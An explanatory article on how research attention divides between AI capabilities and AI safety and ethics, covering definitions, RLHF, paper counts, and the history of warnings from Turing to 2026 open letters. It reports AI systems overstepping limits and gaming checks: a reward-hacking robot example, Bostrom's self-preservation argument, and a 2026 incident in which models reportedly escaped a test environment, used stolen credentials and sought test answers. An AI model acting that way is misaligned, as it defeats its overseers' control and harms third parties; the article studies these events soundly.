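# Why few people study AI risk, and how attention divides between AI capabilities and AI harms

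## What counts as examining AI risk

Most research on artificial intelligence (AI) aims to build systems that can do more. A smaller body of work studies how such systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. That work has grown quickly since about 2023 but remains a small share of AI research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a survey of conference papers, found that it made up about one in twelve accepted papers at two of the largest machine-learning conferences of 2026. People have offered several reasons for the gap, but it is hard to reach the agreement needed to test them about which papers count as research on capabilities and which as research on harms.

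Harm is damage that has happened or is happening, and risk is damage that may happen. The most serious risk is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

### Capabilities, safety and ethics

Capabilities research is work meant to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. An example is a new network design that learns the same task from less data. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University uses a very similar example to show what falls outside safety research. A general gain in accuracy or efficiency may make a system more reliable, but ETO considers the link too indirect to count as safety research.

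AI safety research is work on preventing severe harm from capable AI systems, whether from misalignment (a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend), misuse or loss of control. In red-teaming, for instance, researchers write prompts to try to get past the safeguards of a language model (a system that produces text), so that the developer can fix the weaknesses they find.

AI ethics research covers harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) cites a well-known 2019 example, in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that an algorithm used in health care referred too few Black patients.

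*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes how AI safety and AI ethics grew out of separate traditions. Safety researchers, many of them influenced by philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, tend to attribute a failure to a badly specified objective and look for ways to keep the system under control. Ethics researchers draw more on the social sciences. They tend to trace the same failure to long-standing institutional inequalities that the system has absorbed, and they ask whose interests its objective represents. The two groups share some concerns, including that nobody can see why a model produces the output it does.

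Safety research has no agreed definition. ETO uses a deliberately broad one, which covers work on getting AI systems to do their intended job in real use with few bad side effects. Silva and Oduro count only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Their narrower definition follows the safety policies of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Some topics count as safety research under one definition but not the other.

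| Topic | ETO | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a language model's safeguards | Safety | Safety |
| Robustness of an image classifier to corrupted input | Safety | Reliability |
| Social bias in a language model | Safety | Ethics, unless the paper treats it mainly as a frontier-safety problem |
| Training methods that protect private data | Mostly outside safety | Ethics |

The choice of definition changes the totals a great deal. When Silva and Oduro applied the narrower definition to 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, only 27% qualified. Most of the others dealt with reliability, or with ordinary machine learning that uses words like "safe" in another sense.

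In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) defend a broad reading of AI safety. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers. Reliability engineers have long worked on similar problems in other machines. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see AI safety as a continuation of the practice that made aircraft and medicines safer, and existential risk as one concern within it.

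### A method with two purposes

Some work is hard to classify under any definition. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system on people's judgments of its behaviour.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought the idea to large neural networks. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a formula that scores what the system does, and nobody knows how to write one for a task like scrambling an egg. So they showed a person two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. If two clips have total scores $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted chance that the person prefers clip 1 is

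$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

Two options with equal scores each have an even chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the chance to about 73%. The system then practised to raise its predicted score while new comparisons kept correcting the reward model. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

The paper's introduction gives two reasons for wanting such a method. Hard-to-specify goals had limited what reinforcement learning could do, so solving that problem would widen its uses. The same difficulty lay behind worries that AI systems would pursue objectives at odds with human values, and a way to convey what people actually want would help with that too. Because the paper gives both reasons, even a definition based on researchers' aims does not settle whether it counts as examining AI risk.

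Five years later OpenAI's Alignment team applied the method to GPT-3, the company's large language model. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the team hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's outputs. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, the resulting InstructGPT models made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). When prompted to be respectful, they produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. They did not improve significantly on tests of social bias.

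They were also much better products. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Feedback training for the largest version took under 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training a larger model. They also warned that a model that follows instructions better is easier to misuse. InstructGPT usually did what users asked, even when that could lead to harm.

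RLHF has since become routine. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits it with making the success of ChatGPT possible and treats it as one standard stage in turning a raw language model into a useful one. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field that runs to mid-2026, counted 25 preprints on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Classifying all of these as safety research will show a boom, but excluding them will omit a line of work that safety researchers helped to start and that still shapes how models behave.

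People disagree about whether safety-motivated work on RLHF did harm by speeding up AI capabilities. In the discussion under the online essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant estimated that ChatGPT led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities and credited most of that to RLHF. A researcher who had worked on RLHF replied that ChatGPT had mainly revealed abilities people were underrating, and that ordinary training on good example dialogues would have worked nearly as well. Their views moved closer once they agreed on what counted as investment. In the end, one guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought human-level AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks, and the other guessed 1 to 4 weeks. Both relied mostly on intuition about markets.

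A more general dispute is whether alignment with human preferences belongs under safety at all. Those who think it does distinguish what a system can do from how readily people can direct it, and say that alignment concerns only the latter. Critics answer that people prefer clever assistants, so training a model to please them makes it cleverer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tried to settle the question by measurement. It combined a dozen capability tests into a single score for each of 26 chat models, then compared that score with two popular measures of human preference. The correlations were 79% and 62%. Capability tests correlate with one another at about 68% on average, so the preference measures behaved much like additional capability tests.

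That is good evidence against using those two measures to gauge safety. It is weaker evidence about the training method, because comparing different models cannot isolate the effect of human feedback on any one of them. InstructGPT had the same architecture as GPT-3 but invented fewer facts.

### What each measure misses

Nobody can observe attention directly, so researchers count things that tend to go with it.

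Papers are the easiest to count, but conference proceedings leave out preprints, workshop papers, company reports and forum posts, which together contain much of the safety work, as *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* acknowledges. Counts of companies' own posts can also be incomplete. Finke compared the research output of AI companies in *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, and a commenter pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appeared only on a separate site that the count had probably missed. None of these counts include work that companies never publish.

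Staff numbers come closer to measuring effort. The usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), one person's full-time work. But a headcount normally starts from a list of safety organisations, so it misses people who work elsewhere. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found a link to an organisation or funder on the list it used in only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text was available. The search missed some links, perhaps a tenth of the affiliations, but most people who write safety papers evidently work outside the organisations such a headcount would cover. Counting is also difficult at frontier developers, where the same person may work on both safeguards and speed.

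Funding can be traced mainly where funders publish their grants, since what companies spend on salaries and computing is mostly not public. *A genealogy of AI safety* recorded only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, but research attention to it was about 37 times what that sum would predict. Universities and companies presumably paid for much of the work from budgets that don't appear in grant lists. The purpose of a grant can also be unclear. Open Philanthropy, for years the field's largest donor, spent $43.2 million on technical safety in 2017, and $30 million of that was general support for OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT.

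Surveys can measure stated concern, which is how worried people say they are when asked, and salience, which is how high they rank the issue among all others. Expressing concern takes no effort, and the answer may depend on how the question is worded. It also does not show whether a worried person would change jobs or accept slower progress because of the worry. Salience is a better measure of priorities, but a low rank does not necessarily mean little concern, because a person can take AI risk seriously and still rank paying the rent higher.

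### Number and share

Between 2020 and 2021, the number of safety papers at three large machine-learning conferences rose by about a fifth, from 26 to 31. The total number of accepted papers grew faster, from 3,669 to 4,674, so safety's share fell slightly, from 0.71% to 0.66%.

In Silva and Oduro's sample of ten conferences, the number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, about 38 times as many. The total number of papers nearly tripled over the same years, so safety papers' share of the total became about 13 times as large. Both figures are correct, and a writer who wants to impress or alarm readers can choose between them. The gap between safety papers and other papers still widened, because the conferences published about 1,250 more safety papers in 2025 than in 2020 but nearly 12,000 more papers on everything else.

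Whether the number of people studying AI risk or their share of the field matters more depends on the question. The number matters more for finding a particular flaw, because ten people may be enough whether a thousand or ten thousand others work on capabilities. The share is more informative about how a profession divides its effort, or about whether checking can keep pace if every new system needs its own check.

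### Explanations for the gap

Four explanations come up repeatedly, and more than one of them could be true.

- Companies profit more directly from what a system can do than from its restraint, as Roytburg and Miller argue, so money and careers flow towards capabilities. Some of the damage from a failure would also fall on people who had no part in the decision (economists call this an externality), which weakens the reason to pay for prevention.
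- People's minds handle unfamiliar, severe risks badly. A danger without precedent gives them no experience to reason from, and the thought of catastrophe may make them look away.
- Many AI researchers do not know the arguments for severe risk. They have never rejected the case, because nobody in their part of the field has put it to them.
- Many researchers know the arguments and are unconvinced. They judge the risks to be small or distant, or think that ordinary engineering already deals with them.

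Only the last of these allows that the present division of effort might be about right. The explanations also lead to different expectations. If researchers haven't heard the arguments, hearing them should change some minds, but it should change few if researchers have already weighed and dismissed them. If incentives are the main cause, some people should work on capabilities despite worrying about the risks.

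A separate complaint is that attention goes to the wrong risks, which would be a problem even if total attention doubled. One version, which Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, is that concern with unlikely but extreme dangers draws talent and money away from harms that marginalised groups suffer now. Crowding out is the general term for attention to one kind of risk reducing attention to another. Silva and Oduro apply the complaint to race. Frontier developers' safety policies typically specify what the company must do if a model could help build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Most have no such trigger for racial discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's policies do cover discriminatory outcomes.

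Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that if safety comes to mean preventing extinction, researchers with other concerns may feel shut out of the field, and people who doubt the forecasts of extinction may resist safety measures of any kind. Some engineers, in turn, find the recommendations of ethics research too general to build into a model, since they can't work out from a call for justice what to change in the model's training.

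## Warnings and promotion since 1950

People were warning that machines might escape human control before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing gave a talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, on the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He argued that once machines could think, they would soon surpass human ability. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he said. He suggested no way to prevent this, and the opposition he foresaw was from intellectuals afraid for their jobs.

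The name "artificial intelligence" came four years later, in a funding request. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) proposed that ten men spend two months on making machines use language, form concepts and "improve themselves". It gave self-improvement its own heading and called it worth further study, but did not discuss what might go wrong if it worked.

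Robert Morison, the Rockefeller Foundation official who heard the funding request from the workshop's organizers, was unsure whether there would be money for so visionary a project, according to the encyclopedia article *Dartmouth workshop*. The foundation gave $7,500, a little over half of what they wanted. John McCarthy, who chose the name "artificial intelligence", later said that he had wanted to avoid cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, because he would otherwise have had to accept its founder, Norbert Wiener, as a guru or argue with him.

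### Wiener, Samuel and Good

Wiener became a prominent critic of the new machines, and in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) he attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He cited a checkers (draughts) program that reviewed past games and changed how it scored positions. After 10 to 20 hours of training, it could beat its programmer.

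Wiener reasoned that the maker of a learning machine may not understand what it is doing, and that if the machine is also fast, the maker may understand too late to act. An operator with a working off switch may still not know when to use it. He concluded that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". For example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles, and a machine that learned to fight nuclear war from war games might win on points while its own country was destroyed. Wiener also rejected the idea that people always gain by using new powers as fast as possible.

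Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program at IBM, replied in the same journal, *Science*, four months later. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions it seemed to have were the programmer's. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two years later he told *Fortune* that an artificial brain able to act independently was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. After Wiener's death, Samuel (1981) wrote in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judged his fears largely unjustified.

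Samuel was right about the computers of his time, which did far more good than harm. He was also responding to a concern Wiener had raised, that machines could come to dominate people. But his reply does not address the bottle factory. The machine there needs no will of its own to cause harm, because it does exactly what its owner told it to do and the owner asked for the wrong thing.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, both promoted machine intelligence and warned about it. Good (1966) argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every such task could design a better machine, and so on, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how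 to keep it under control". Wiener had doubted that such a machine could be docile, because "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Yet Good wanted the machine soon. A Roanoke College page about him quotes his claim that human survival depended on "the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". In a 1998 autobiographical note, he suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction".

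The belief that such machines were far away can hardly explain why early AI researchers ignored these warnings. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), the *Fortune* article for which Samuel gave his odds, also reported the forecasts of his more optimistic colleagues. In 1957 Herbert Simon had predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, and with three years left he stood by his prediction. Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth proposers, expected computers to be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years. Both men treated these advances as goals to work towards.

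### The quarrel over Weizenbaum's book

By the 1970s many of these forecasts had visibly failed, and funders reacted. In Britain the head of the Science Research Council asked the hydrodynamicist James Lighthill to assess the field so that the council could decide which requests to support, as McCarthy recounts in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. Lighthill's 1973 report was scathing about the lack of results, and British support for AI shrank, mainly for that reason rather than because of concern about danger.

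Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected on moral grounds. He had written a program that imitated a psychotherapist and was dismayed when people treated it as a sympathetic listener. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that there are things computers ought not to do and research that people ought not to do. McCarthy circulated a hostile review. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) replied that he saw no limit in principle to how intelligent a computer could become, but that its intelligence would still be "alien" in some human affairs because it could not grow up as a person does. He argued that patients of a machine therapist would learn to see themselves as objects. He also wrote that the US Defense Department, the chief sponsor of speech recognition research, regarded it as a step towards an automated battlefield, and he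 expected governments to use the technology for eavesdropping.

In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) agreed to drop a remark linking Weizenbaum's book to the politics of the new left, and admitted that he had overstated the role of science in knowledge. But he defended the Defense Department, and he accused people who wanted to assess technologies in advance of seeking "power of approval over scientific work". Weizenbaum had called some research obscene, and McCarthy asked how a poor graduate student in AI could be sure of not being guilty of such research. He proposed a public debate at MIT, with questions such as whether it was immoral to test a psychiatric program if researchers took the usual medical precautions.

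Others thought the way Weizenbaum argued had hurt his case. Benjamin Kuipers (1976), in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, found important concerns behind the book's "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations". Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist who had contributed to early AI, conceded that the prophecies of the 1950s had been "simply wrong". In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, he worried that sweeping criticism would discredit researchers with modest aims, and he doubted that Weizenbaum could tell which inventions were dangerous. He came close to Wiener in arguing that programs would grow too complex for their programmers to vouch for, so people should trust them only after testing, as they would any other experiment.

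Some of the best-informed people in the field answered the early critics. This is evidence against unfamiliarity as the reason few leaders of the time studied AI risk, though it is only weak evidence about everyone else.

### Organised research on risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000. It was one of the first organisations to take up Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, and its original aim was to speed the arrival of a machine that could improve itself. Yudkowsky expected a highly intelligent machine to have good aims, but he changed his mind within a few years. By 2005 the institute had shifted its work to making such a machine safe. It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

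Mainstream researchers were still doubtful. Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. It met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA research in 1975. Panel members reported general scepticism about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control, but they wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, which is also the aim of much AI safety research today.

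Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, warned about the risks of advanced AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. He also argued that a capable machine would have reason to protect itself and gather resources, since both help with nearly every goal.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, brought academics and company researchers together in Puerto Rico. An open letter recommended research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it, which they could do without accepting a forecast of catastrophe. The signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook and later a leading critic of warnings about extinction. Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million, and that summer it distributed about $7 million among 37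 projects.

Much of the earlier writing had been philosophy, or mathematics about idealised reasoners. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, restated the subject as experiments that a machine-learning researcher could run. In its running example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because going round it is slower, or earn its reward for a clean room by shutting off its camera so that it sees no mess. The second failure is an example of reward hacking, in which a system gets the reward without doing the task.

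Some people who warned about AI also helped found labs to build it. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that December he helped launch OpenAI. Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic. Their reasoning resembled Good's argument in 1965 that if somebody is going to build the machine, it should be somebody careful.

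### Harm from systems already in use

The best-known early studies in AI ethics instead took systems that companies had already sold and examined how they affected people.

*Machine Bias* (2016), a ProPublica investigation, examined software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the software had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher-risk. The software's maker replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. Mathematicians then showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot be fair in both senses. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8%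 for lighter-skinned men. When researchers retested the same companies' programs about a year later, the gap had narrowed considerably.

These researchers could name a product and the people it failed, and its maker could fix it and have someone measure the result. People who worried about superintelligence could not point to a comparable failure to fix and measure, and many AI researchers gave this as their main reason for not joining them.

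### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. LeCun has similarly argued that nobody in 1930 could have said how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had built one, and that engineers made jets extremely reliable once they existed. In 2024 he added that researchers needed at least a hint of a design for a machine smarter than a house cat before worrying about how to control machines much smarter than people.

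The jokes rest on a serious claim about engineering, which is that safety depends on the details of a design. People who work on safety before they know the design will guess wrong about the machine, and their solutions will not fit it. Their work also takes time away from discriminatory software and lost jobs, which are problems now. The history of the field gives the engineering claim some support. MIRI spent years on the mathematics of idealised agents, but companies use little of that work to train language models. The methods they do use, such as human feedback, developed alongside the systems.

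The computer scientist Stuart Russell has given the standard reply to the claim that worrying about AI risk is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He pointed out that people were already spending billions to develop advanced AI, so a better comparison would be sending everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. No one can count on a long warning, either. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of power from atoms as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard, irritated by a newspaper report of the speech, thought of the nuclear chain reaction almost at once. The right time to start working on a danger depends on how long the solution will take as well as on how far off the danger is.

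Ng's premise no longer holds. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an internal test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models found an unknown software flaw, used stolen credentials and tried to get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. By September Claude was writing more than 90% of the code added at Anthropic, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*.

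LeCun's argument for putting off safety work applied only until there was a design to study. Engineers now have one, so his own comparison with jets favours working on its safety. A cat still gets around a cluttered room better than these systems do, but they do not need that ability to break into a company. He also had a point about learning from real machines. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, and OpenAI could then investigate what had happened. However, jets became safe through crashes that the rest of the world survived, and that method fails for an accident from which nobody recovers.

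Russell's side was right that time could run short, since the break-in came only eleven years after Ng's remark. Its case that an early start helps is weaker. Amodei and his colleagues had described reward hacking ten years before the OpenAI models did something close to a textbook case of it, and the problem was still unsolved.

### Open letters and summits

ChatGPT's success in late 2022 spread the argument beyond the laboratories. In March 2023 FLI published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. More than 30,000 people signed, but no major developer paused. Gebru and three researchers who had written an earlier critique of language models with her replied that the letter focused on imaginary digital minds and left out what companies were already doing to workers and to the people whose data they took.

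Two months later the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 scientists and executives signed it, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in 'risk of extinction'* (2023). They included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These executives were warning about technology their own companies were building, whereas in 1960 the builder of the most impressive learning machine had told the public not to worry. LeCun did not sign the statement.

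Sceptics responded quickly. Geoff Schaefer of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton told InformationWeek, in *Tech Leaders Endorse AI 'Extinction' Bombshell Statement*, that the sentence was both accurate and overly alarmist. Susannah Shattuck of Credo AI, which sells AI governance tools, accepted that there might be a small chance of enormous harm. She thought the development of safety measures should keep pace with that of the systems, which few people on any side would now say has happened.

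Governments took up AI risk at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. They have held three summits since, each with a new title.

| Meeting | Title | Main result or theme |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU acknowledged potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Sixteen companies promised to set out how they would handle severe risks; governments added innovation and inclusion to the agenda |
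| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | About 60 countries backed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI; the US and Britain refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | The Indian hosts chose the themes of people, planet and progress |

In Paris, US vice-president JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Severe risk was no longer the reason for meeting, but the wider agenda included concerns that ethics researchers had accused the first summit of neglecting, and it gave poorer countries a reason to come. The institutes and the international scientific report that began around Bletchley also continued.

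Demands grew outside government. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The Center for AI Safety newsletter reported that over 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians of the left and the right.

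### Pacing the Frontier

A week after the Hugging Face disclosure, employees of the frontier developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Good had called this an intelligence explosion, and the Dartmouth proposers had hoped to study machine self-improvement in their summer project. The employees said that competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

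Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counts 1,224 signatures by the following day. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Olah and John Schulman, who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei and three others, also signed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman, who had long favoured moving fast, said the pace of development might have to be limited to give society time to adapt.

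Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement far too mild. He wrote that if some engineers put the chance of a bridge collapsing at a few per cent and others at over ninety, the authorities would close it at once, and no one would begin by praising the commutes it might make possible. Mowshowitz defended the mildness as necessary to get so many senior people to sign.

The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports several analysts' view that the companies' warnings helped them shape future rules and look responsible before selling shares. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction also drew attention away from military AI that was already killing people. President Trump dismissed the danger as a "hoax" meant to help China.

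Marketing doesn't explain the signatures well, although the companies certainly gave up little, since the statement left them free to continue. Nearly a quarter of the people who signed on the first day did so anonymously, and an anonymous signature brings no one any credit. One OpenAI employee, Geoff Penington, wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big gains in training and now rather wished it were harder. As the incentive explanation predicts, people who say such things go on working, even though they must have heard the arguments.

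Politicians responded within weeks. US Representative Gottheimer (2026) backed the employees and called for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*. State lawmakers described the summer's incidents as a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

### The statement against Anthropic

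CAIS, whose one-sentence statement on AI risk Amodei had signed in 2023, publicly criticised his company in November 2026. The day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, CAIS released a statement it had organised, which said "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." CAIS accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about it, and of weakening its promises. In February, Anthropic had dropped a commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures fell short. CAIS also accused it of lobbying to weaken proposed laws in California and New York.

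About 80 prominent people signed the petition at the start, and more than 1,000 had signed within a week, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The signatories included both people who want AI to advance faster and people who want it to stop, so a signature is better evidence of distrust of Anthropic than of fear of AI. Investors still paid more than $81 billion for the shares, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

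Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* describes Anthropic's leaders as roughly the only funders of AI safety organisations, and says that researchers hold back criticism for fear of losing grants or jobs. The funding claim seems overstated, given Open Philanthropy's long record of grants. Still, Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and researchers who depend on such gifts would have an obvious reason not to criticise the company.

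### Those who did not sign

People rarely write down fear of that kind, and what else the archives hold often depends on chance. McCarthy's quarrel with Weizenbaum is easy to follow because Stanford's AI laboratory kept backups of its computer files. Lederberg wrote his review for *The New York Times Book Review*, which accepted it but, as far as he knew, never printed it. The record is good evidence of what particular people argued and when they changed their minds, but not of how common their views were.

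The 2026 statement shows how much can remain unknown. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a first-day copy of the list, which has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. Only 70 people left a comment. Mowshowitz quotes a rough count in which signers made up 9.8% of the staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The other 25,000 or so employees may have disagreed, agreed but kept quiet to protect their careers, or not seen the statement in time. It is also unknown how many students read Wiener or Weizenbaum and chose a different subject.

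## Counts of research papers

The broadest count of safety research covers about 1.2 million English-language articles on AI from 2017 to 2022. ETO's *The state of global AI research* estimated that 2% of them were about safety, compared with 32% about computer vision and 15% about robotics. The safety share was this low even though ETO also counted work on robustness, explanation and bias.

*How we define AI safety tools* describes how ETO trained a classifier to identify safety articles, because a million articles were too many to read. Staff first labelled a sample by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules based on keywords and other clues, and kept each rule that was correct for at least 74% of the articles it marked as safety. ETO used these rules to label a much larger set of articles, then trained the classifier on that set. ETO warns that the results are estimates.

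The 2% figure is approximate, even by ETO's own numbers. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports about 30,000 safety articles for the same years, which is 2.5% of 1.2 million. The six-year average also hides a rise in safety's share, which must have nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022, since safety articles grew by 315% and AI articles as a whole by 121%.

A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 safety articles for 2018 to 2023 and again put their share of AI research at about 2%. Safety articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles overall. By comparison, ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counted nearly 200,000 articles on medical uses of AI between 2019 and 2024, about a tenth of all AI research in English.

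Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reported ETO's figures by country. Safety made up 5% of AI papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021, but only 1% of those from China, though ETO's data covered little of the research published in Chinese. Semafor also noted that ETO's parent centre had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, whose main backer advocates AI safety. It doubted that 30,000 papers was a small number for such a young technology, and asked how many papers on car safety anyone had written before the Model T. A small share doesn't prove neglect, but the comparison with cars doesn't quite fit, because American courts and hospitals were already using AI when researchers wrote these papers.

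### Growth at the main conferences

Machine-learning researchers compete to publish at three conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, which accept between a fifth and a third of submissions. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers the conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. Based on its title and abstract, each paper was assigned to one of four classes: safety, ethics and fairness, reliability and explanation, or general capabilities. The safety class covered work on misalignment and other dangers from highly capable systems.

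| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Safety's share of papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The timing is consistent with researchers changing subject because of ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022. The 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place at the time of the count, but safety's share is similar at all three conferences, so the missing papers probably won't change the figure much.

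Silva and Oduro covered the same three conferences and seven others, including the main ones for language processing and for AI ethics. They classified 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025. They used one model to pick out papers that might be about safety or ethics, and a second to check those more closely and keep only the ones in which the safety or ethics concern was at least as important as any other goal. Nearly a third of the possible safety papers failed that test, leaving 2,182 safety papers. Safety rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when safety papers overtook ethics papers, 1,282 to 1,213.

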